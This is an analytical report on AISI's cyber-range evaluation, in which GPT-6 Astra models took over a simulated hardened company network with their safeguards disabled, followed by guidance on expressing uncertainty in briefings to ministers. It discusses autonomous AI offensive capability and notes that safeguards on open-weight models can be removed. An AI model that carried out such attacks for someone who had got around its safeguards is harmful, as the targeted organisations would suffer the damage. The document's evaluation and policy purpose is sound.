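Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the technical report in detail. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that protects individual computers. The AI model starts with access to the network but no login details. It has to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research section's main administrator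 account, which would give it control of the Windows computers there. AISI gave the models this objective and no hints.

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian account, says the behaviour supports OpenAI's judgement that both models are at its Critical level for cyber capability. Officials who had read OpenAI's September classification of GPT-6 Astra now also had a demonstration from an outside tester.

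Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut the other run short. AISI describes this as success in "every completed run", meaning every run that was not interrupted. A hurried reader could take "completed" to mean that the model completed the attack, which would make the claim true of any model that succeeded even once.

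The exact 95% interval is 74% to 100% for 12 successes in 12 runs, and 72% to 100% for 11 in 11. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would reduce its lower bound to 62%. Leaving the run out is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to the AI model. It would be harder to justify if AISI had lost several runs, because a run in which the AI model is struggling lasts longer and is therefore more likely to be interrupted by a fault.

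An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Neither the introduction to AISI's post nor the articles by Help Net Security and Mathur give the number of attempts. The 95% upper bound on Sol's success rate would be 63% after three failures and 22% after 12, so the evidence that Sol cannot do the task could be weak. The evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at the task is still strong, because even two failures by Sol would differ significantly from Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts (p ≈ 0.011).

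All of these runs used one network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) described them as 12 tests, which suggests 12 different challenges. A reader would reasonably take that as much better evidence about other networks.

### What made the test easier or harder

AISI disclosed many differences between the range and a real attack. Help Net Security reports most of them, and Mathur adds that the AI models had no internet access. The effects in the table are inferences from these differences.

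| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| The AI models' cyber safeguards were off | Overstates what public versions will do, but not what they could do for someone who gets around the safeguards |
| No human or AI team responded to the attack | Overstates success wherever such a team is on duty |
| A router fault exposed internal systems | Overstates success for an attacker who starts outside |
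| Some Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, were off | Overstates success where they are on |
| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Overstates success against up-to-date systems |
| The AI models had no internet access | May understate success, since a real attacker could look things up |
| AISI's own scaffold and budget, with no human help | Understates what a skilled attacker with better tools could do |
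| A small network with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear |

The router fault let an AI model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network, and so reach protected systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the AI models unintentionally started from "a position of assumed compromise". Neither model had shown that it could get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

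If Sol had the same advantage, the fault does not affect the comparison between models, but it does make a failed forecast harder to interpret. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no AI model released in 2026 would solve the range. STREAM recommends publishing predictions like this so that outsiders can check an evaluator's record. The prediction was wrong about the range as it ran, but nobody has tested whether it would also have been wrong about the range AISI meant to build.

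### "Floor, not a ceiling"

The Jakarta Post reported that AISI called its findings a conservative estimate of the two models' capabilities, "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI thought that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, and that the new behaviour pointed to abilities beyond those demonstrated.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, published a companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its author, deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh, wrote that the results did not prove that AI could "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also said in Infosecurity Magazine that the results provided no evidence that an AI model could evade a capable security team.

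An official who hears only AISI's remark will probably adjust upwards from the test result, and one who hears only Haigh's will adjust downwards. Both remarks can be right, because AISI's is about how capable the AI models are and Haigh's is about how much one simulated network can show about real organisations. All 12 runs on Zero Energy succeeded, so it cannot measure any further ability. An AI model could be much more capable than the range can measure and still fail against a company whose security staff notice it within an hour.

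A report that describes a result as a floor also needs to state the conditions under which it holds. In April, the AI Security Institute gave both the lower bound and its conditions when it wrote that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access to the network. A similar sentence for December would be, "With access to internal systems and no defenders responding, both AI models can take over a hardened network of this kind without human help." The December result is not a floor for an attacker who starts outside the network, because the AI models did not have to break in.

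Help Net Security reports that Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest AI models could compromise some share of British corporate networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. This fits his caution about hardened organisations, since the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. But the claim is hard to use because "perhaps" could weaken "likely" by any amount, and "some share" could mean one network in a hundred or half of them.

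The caveat about safeguards may not apply for long, because anyone who has a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. Haigh cited AISI reporting that open-weight models lag behind the leading ones by four to six months, and expected some with abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. OpenAI began to release Astra in September 2026, so that lag would mean comparable open-weight models arrive between January and March 2027. The absence of defenders will still limit what the result shows, however widely such models spread.

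### What reached the press

Six press accounts included different parts of this. *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, from the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, was one of the most complete. In the table, "Indirectly" means that the article mentions safeguards or security teams as obstacles for real attackers without explaining that the test had none.

| Account | Safeguards off | No defenders | Router fault | AISI's "floor" | NCSC's limit | Time for GPT-6.2 Astra |
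|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | In substance | Yes | Median |
| Fakti.bg | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Fastest |
| Mathur | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes | No | No | None |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Yes | Indirectly | No | No | Yes | None |
| The Jakarta Post | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Fastest |
| Engadget | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Both |

Five of the six accounts stated outright that the safeguards were disabled, making this the most consistently reported detail. Only three mentioned the router fault, which changes what the AI models achieved. Someone who read Engadget's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra "broke in on the first try" would naturally picture an attacker starting from outside.

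Only Help Net Security gave both AISI's reasons for thinking the AI models might be more capable than the result showed and the NCSC's reasons for caution about applying it to real organisations. The Jakarta Post and Engadget reported that the result was a minimum, while Infosecurity Magazine and Fakti.bg reported limits on what it proved. Officials who read different outlets could therefore adjust the result in opposite directions.

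Mathur rightly opened with the caveat that breaking into a network is different from starting inside it, but then wrongly described Zero Energy as a "weakly defended company network". That was AISI's description of The Last Ones.

The reported times differ because they are different statistics from the same 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) and Engadget's article both headlined the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security gave the median, 15.4 hours and $168, and Engadget included both figures in its text. CursDeGuvernare gave the $168 as an average cost, but an average can differ a lot from a median if a few runs are very long. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

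The fastest time, unlike the median, tends to fall as the evaluator makes more runs, because each extra run is another chance to beat it. If the runs are alike, a thirteenth would have a one in 13 chance of beating 5 hours 18 minutes.

An attacker could still get the faster time by starting 12 runs at once and stopping when the first one succeeds. If the results were similar to AISI's, this would take about five hours and cost about $600, because the attacker would have to pay for all 12 runs. A security team deciding how quickly it must respond should therefore plan for five hours or less, while $168 is the better guide to the cost of a typical single attack.

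## Guidance for report writers, applied to one briefing

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists wrote about uncertain threats for governments long before AI evaluators did. Both use official scales to state how likely something is and, separately, how sound the basis for that judgement is. Guidance on AI evaluation is newer and deals mostly with how to run a test and report its score. Someone briefing a minister on a dangerous-capability evaluation needs both kinds of advice, which sometimes conflict.

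### Three official scales

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes a "Probability Yardstick" that ties likelihood terms to seven probability ranges, from "remote chance" (up to about 5%) to "almost certain" (about 95% and above). Analysts use these terms instead of numbers because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% might look too precise.

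Analysts rate their confidence in the judgement as high, moderate or low, considering how good their information was, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where possible, what would increase their confidence.

American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which dates from 2015 and also has seven probability ranges. These differ from the seven equal steps that Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser used in their experiment. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has its own likelihood scale and five levels of confidence. IPCC authors choose a confidence level by judging the quality of the evidence and how well different lines of evidence agree.

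The same probability can get a different label on each scale:

| Probability | UK yardstick | ICD 203 | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Remote chance | Almost no chance | Very unlikely |
| 15% | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 42% | Realistic possibility | Unlikely | About as likely as not |
| 60% | Likely | Likely | About as likely as not |
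| 78% | No term | Likely | Likely |
| 85% | Highly likely | Very likely | Likely |

The 42% row is the most worrying for governments that share assessments. A British analyst would call the event a realistic possibility and an American would call it unlikely, even though they agree on the probability. The climate panel's ranges overlap one another. Its "likely" means 66% or more, so it covers an event with a 99% probability, while the British "likely" stops at about 75%.

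The British ranges have gaps between them, so no term covers 78%. An analyst with that estimate has to decide whether it is nearer to "likely" or "highly likely". This is slightly inconvenient, but it may prevent arguments over one or two percentage points that nobody can justify.

None of the scales works well for rare disasters, since "remote chance" covers both 0.1% and 5%. The climate panel's scale is slightly better because it has a separate term for anything below 1%. For severe harms, a writer should therefore give the number as well as the term.

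A more general reason to print the numbers is that readers may not understand the yardstick's terms as intended. The review that Friedman and colleagues used puts the usual meaning of "unlikely" at about 16%, which is outside both the British and the American range for that word, although the UK government says the yardstick's terms match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, a guide for British government analysts, recommends a numerical probability supported by words, except for readers who already know an established scale. That exception may cover intelligence customers, but a health or industry minister reading about an AI model may never have seen the yardstick.

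### One sentence or two

ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The climate panel regularly does so. In its 2018 report on global warming of 1.5°C, it stated with "high confidence" that warming was likely to reach that level between 2030 and 2052. The British guidance treats likelihood and confidence as separate frameworks but has no rule against putting both in one sentence.

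The American rule prevents misunderstandings. "We have low confidence that the AI model can take over the network" could mean that the model probably can't, or that it probably can but the evidence is thin. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" can lead readers to infer a much lower probability than "unlikely" alone would.

But when the likelihood and the confidence rating are in separate sentences, an adviser can copy the likelihood and leave out the confidence rating without noticing. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit warns that clients who pass analysis on often keep the central numbers and drop the caveats.

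For a minister's briefing, the best compromise is probably two adjacent sentences, with the reason for the rating in the second. Writers on AI evaluations also need to be careful with the word "confidence", since it has a third sense in "95% confidence interval". If a page has both a 95% confidence interval and a low confidence rating, some readers will think they contradict each other. The simplest solution is to keep "confidence" for the rating and describe the interval in other words.

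### Why the pairs do not match

A likelihood can include both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, so the distinction between likelihood and confidence is not the same as the distinction between those two kinds of uncertainty. A 40% chance that the next run succeeds reflects both the variation between runs and the evaluator's doubt about the true success rate. If the question is whether an AI model has some ability at all, the likelihood may reflect only epistemic uncertainty.

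Confidence is not a measure of epistemic uncertainty either. When a fair coin has landed but is hidden under someone's hand, the uncertainty about it is entirely epistemic. An analyst could still give heads a 50% probability with high confidence, because the basis for that figure is as sound as it could be. Chance variation in the world can also lower a confidence rating, because British analysts have to consider how quickly a situation is changing, and some of that change may be random.

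So a minister cannot infer from a low rating that more testing would help. Another test could help if the rating is low because the evaluator tested only one network, but not if it is low because attackers' tools change every month. The British system's explanatory statement is therefore more useful than the rating itself.

### What AI guidance and law ask for

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance still appears to be a draft. One of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the guidance recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

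Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes a passage from NIST's draft that matters more for a briefing. According to the passage, an analysis may not account for factors such as the prompt format or task conditions, and changes in these may introduce "random or systematic variations". NIST therefore recognises that a correctly calculated interval can leave out important sources of error.

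The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further and warn against treating a single run as proof of a reliable capability. They had tested 14 AI models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly.

That is good advice for a company choosing an AI model to do its accounts. It matters less for misuse, since an attacker can often try again. But the Princeton researchers' distinction between fixed and unpredictable failures is useful to defenders. If an AI model always fails against the same kind of network, the network's owners have some protection for now. If it fails at random, they have less, because an attacker who keeps trying needs only one attempt to succeed.

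NIST has also begun work on human uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February. ("SI" is super intelligence.)

*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluations but not the interpretation of their results. It also excludes tests of agents, expert assessments and human uplift studies, so it does not directly cover a cyber range or a laboratory trial. Its instruction to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals is one bullet point in a section on debugging.

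Two of its other recommendations would help a report writer more. Evaluators should choose a statistic that suits their purpose, such as a worst-case figure instead of an average for a risk assessment. They should also agree on their experiments and draft the report of the results before they start work on the AI model. A team that has already written what it will say if the model succeeds in fewer than three runs has less freedom to choose a convenient interpretation later.

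*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), is closer to what a briefing needs. It asks evaluators to explain a test's purpose and method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. It also asks them to say whether the test represents a single attempt or a user who asks in hundreds of different ways. Like STREAM, it accepts that some details should stay private, and it suggests different versions of the report for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer.

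ISED wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval. In its example, an AI model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the interval is 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval. ISED describes this as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with similar questions. That explanation is common but not quite right. Chance would also affect the score on the repeat, so that score would fall inside the first interval only about 83% of the time.

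ISED also suggests that when two AI models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one model is better. This is correct for its example, scores of 83 and 87, but as a general rule it fails when both models answered the same questions. Scores of 83 and 90 also have overlapping intervals, but if the second model correctly answered every question the first did, plus seven more, the difference is significant (p ≈ 0.016).

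Only the EU's requirements are connected to a law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result follows from the test), external validity (the result applies outside the test) and reproducibility (the result is similar when someone else repeats the test). An interval from repeated runs does little to show external validity.

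The Code also asks developers to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for uncertainty in the assessment, including weak elicitation. For example, a developer that considers a 50% success rate unacceptable might act at 30%, because better elicitation could add 20 percentage points. Choosing the margin still takes judgement, but the developer has to state how wrong it thinks the test could be.

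### An invented case

The following case and its figures are invented. A state testing institute has two weeks to test an AI model that its developer plans to release next month. With the model's safeguards off, the institute runs it against a simulated small-company network that nobody is defending. The model takes over the network in 4 of 10 runs at the standard budget of 50 million tokens, and in 7 of 10 at double the budget. A minister has to decide whether to pay for emergency security help for small firms before the release.

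A poor briefing might say:

> The AI model has a 40% success rate in cyberattacks, rising 75% with more computing power.

The arithmetic is correct, since seven is 75% more than four. But a hurried reader could think the rate rises *to* 75%. The increase is also very sensitive to luck. With one more success at the standard budget, the increase would have been 40%, and with one fewer, 133%. "Cyberattacks" also suggests a variety of targets, but the institute tested only one.

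**The question.** The minister wants to know whether criminals could use the AI model against small firms. The test answers a narrower question, and the briefing should say so before it gives any numbers:

> We tested whether the AI model could take over one simulated company network without human help. It could.

One success is enough to justify "It could", so that sentence needs no interval.

**Counts before percentages.** The next sentence replaces "40%" and "75%" with what happened:

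> It succeeded in 4 of 10 runs at our standard computing budget, and in 7 of 10 separate runs at double that budget.

The word "separate" matters because luck could explain the difference between two sets of runs. If the institute had instead let the first ten runs continue, the number of successes could not have fallen, and three more successes would show directly that the extra budget had helped. The two analyses used earlier for Claude Mythos Preview again give p ≈ 0.37 and a probability of about 90% that the larger budget helps. "Probably helped, but we cannot say by how much" is a fair summary of both.

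**The interval and what it covers.** The exact 95% intervals are 12% to 74% for four successes and 35% to 93% for seven. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit advises against presenting a range as the final analysis if it leaves out substantial uncertainties. These intervals leave out nearly everything except luck, so the same sentence has to say that:

> Allowing only for luck between runs, success rates from about 35% to 95% on this network are consistent with the second result.

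This wording is accurate, and it avoids both the word "confidence" and the suggestion that the true rate has a 95% chance of being in the range.

The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit also advises against using 95% intervals by default, and suggests asking how much risk the decision-maker wants to plan for. If the minister only needs to know the AI model's minimum capability, a one-sided 95% lower limit on its success rate would be more useful. For seven successes in ten runs, that limit is 39%.

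If each attempt is independent and has a 35% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 99% chance of at least one success. The width of this interval therefore makes little difference to whether a persistent attacker would get into this network, provided that nobody notices the failed attempts.

**The untested conditions.** The full list would be long. The ones that matter most to the minister are:

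> We tested one network. No security staff responded to the attacks, and the developer's safeguards were off. We did not try other tools or a larger budget.

**The direction of likely error.** A list of conditions leaves the reader to work out whether the result is too high or too low. In this case it depends on the firm and the attacker:

> The result probably overstates the danger to firms that monitor their networks, but it may understate what a skilled group could do to other firms.

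The institute should not try to combine these into one overall direction. The two errors affect different firms, so they do not cancel out.

**A likelihood term with its numbers.** The minister's question is about real firms, and no calculation on 20 runs of one exercise can answer it. Suppose the institute asks six of its security specialists how likely it is that the AI model, with the larger budget and ten attempts at each, could take over most small company networks that nobody monitors. Their estimates run from 55% to 80%, with a median of 65%. On the British yardstick, that is "likely":

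> We judge it likely (55% to 75%) that criminals who got around the safeguards could use the AI model to take over most small company networks that nobody monitors, given about ten attempts at each.

The 65% is close to the 70% success rate only by coincidence. If the AI model had succeeded in all ten runs, the specialists might still have said 65%, because their main doubt is whether the test network resembles real ones. A briefing that gave both percentages close together would encourage readers to think one came from the other, which is another reason to report the test results as counts.

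**A confidence rating with its reason.** The information is poor, because it comes from a single network, and attackers' tools are changing quickly. The rating should be low:

> We have low confidence in this judgement because we tested only one network and relied on our specialists' experience to compare it with real ones.

**What would change the judgement.** Suppose the institute could test five more networks, with ten runs on each. If the claim about most networks is true, assume that the AI model takes over each new network with probability 0.6, and if it is false, with probability 0.3. Starting from 65%, the odds that the claim is true after $k$ successes are

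$$\frac{0.65}{0.35} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{k} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{5-k}$$

which gives:

| Networks taken over | Probability of the claim | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | Almost certain |
| 4 | 94% | No term |
| 3 | 83% | Highly likely |
| 2 | 58% | Likely |
| 1 | 28% | Unlikely |
| 0 | 10% | Highly unlikely |

The 0.6 and 0.3 are assumptions, and other values would change the figures. Writing them down before the test is still worthwhile, because the institute then cannot explain away an unexpected result.

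### The finished version

With the judgement first, the briefing becomes:

> We judge it likely (55% to 75%) that criminals who got around this AI model's safeguards could use it to take over most small company networks that nobody monitors, given about ten attempts at each. Our confidence is low, because we tested only one network and relied on our specialists' experience to compare it with real ones. In the test, the model took over the network without human help in 4 of 10 runs at our standard computing budget, and in 7 of 10 separate runs at double that budget. The larger budget probably helped, but we cannot say by how much. Allowing only for luck between runs, the second result is consistent with success rates from about 35% to 95% on this network. No security staff responded to the attacks, so the result probably overstates the danger to firms that monitor their networks. For other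 firms, it may understate what a skilled group could do, since we tried only one set of tools and no budget above double the standard one. We could test five more networks in two weeks. If the model took over three or more, we would raise our estimate to at least highly likely (80% or more). If it took over one or none, we would lower it to unlikely or less (35% or below).

The briefing doesn't follow the order of the steps because the evaluator works from the test to the judgement, while the minister needs the judgement first. It also leaves out the p-value, the names of the statistical methods and the 12% to 74% interval. Those belong in a technical annex, where an adviser can check them.

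### How far to round

Rounding adds a small error of its own. If a writer rounds to the nearest $u$ percentage points, and the standard error was $SE$ to begin with, the total becomes roughly

$$\sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{u^2}{12}}$$

When $u$ equals the standard error, rounding increases the total error by only 4%. So a writer can round to the largest convenient unit (0.1, 1, 5 or 10 points) that is no bigger than the standard error. The score on the 600 chemistry questions had a standard error of 1.9 points, so it can be reported as a whole percentage. Four successes in ten runs give a standard error of about 15 points, so that success rate can be reported only to the nearest 10 points.

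The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit suggests writing 40% instead of 38.7% if the uncertainty is greater than one percentage point. By the rule above, 40% is too coarse for a standard error of one or two points, where 39% would be better, but it is reasonable once the standard error reaches about five points.

A few cases need their own treatment:

| Result | Write | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 runs | "4 of 10 runs" | "40.0%" |
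| 403 of 600 questions | "67%" | "67.17%" |
| No successes in 300 runs | "None of 300 runs; the true rate could be as high as about 1%" | "0%" |
| 12 successes in 12 runs | "All 12 runs" | "100% reliable" |
| An estimate of 24.9% against a threshold of 25% | "Too close to the threshold to say which side it is on" | "25%, threshold reached" |
| A time horizon of 11 h 59 min, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours | "About 12 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 66 is plausible" | "11 h 59 min" |

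The endpoints of an interval need no more digits than the estimate. In the invented briefing, 35% to 93% became "about 35% to 95%", which does not affect any decision the minister might make.

Writers should round only after finishing their calculations. In the laboratory trial with novices, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. Rounding the two rates to 5% and 7% first would give 0.71.

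For small probabilities, the Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit recommends keeping the same denominator throughout. "1 in 100" and "2 in 100" are easy to compare, but some readers may think "1 in 50" is smaller than "1 in 100".

### Whether the caveats bury the warning

The finished briefing is four paragraphs long, up from one line in the poor version. A minister with 20 other papers to read may remember only "low confidence" and conclude that nothing needs doing. An adviser could reasonably argue that a short, slightly overstated warning would have protected more firms.

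Choosing caveats more strictly is part of the answer. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit describes long lists as unhelpful and recommends putting the two or three caveats with the greatest effect first and explaining what they mean for the decision. Writers can choose these by asking whether the minister might decide differently without each one. By that test, "one network" stays, and so does "nobody monitors", because it determines which firms need help. The 35% to 95% range can be left out, since a persistent attacker would probably succeed at either end of it.

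The report should also say what the uncertainty means for the decision. With the costs from the earlier example, 25 units for the help and 100 for the attacks it would prevent, help is worth paying for if the specialists' claim is more than 25% likely. At 65%, it clearly is. Of the six possible results of the extra test, only that of no networks taken over would bring the probability below 25%, and on the assumptions above, the chance of that is about 7%.

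The extra test would therefore save the minister about one unit on average, which is not worth a delay that might leave firms exposed. Low confidence in the judgement is compatible with high confidence in the decision, and the briefing should say so. A version for the top of the page, or for a minister who has 20 seconds, could be:

> It is likely (55% to 75%) that criminals could use this AI model to take over most unmonitored networks at small firms. The model succeeded in 7 of 10 runs on the one undefended network we tried. We are unsure how typical that network is, but another test would probably not change the case for helping firms now.

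This is about 60 words, and the warning comes first. The number of runs and the conditions are in the same sentence, so anyone who quotes "7 of 10" is likely to quote "one undefended network" with it. That matters most for readers the institute will never meet. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit recommends explaining to close colleagues why a central number could mislead on its own, and asking to see later documents before they go out.

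The objection still has some force when the estimate is close to the point at which the minister would act. If the specialists had said 30% instead of 65%, the caveats might have persuaded the minister to wait. But if the case for action persuades only a reader who does not know about the single network, it is weaker than the one-line version suggested, and the minister is entitled to know that before spending the money.
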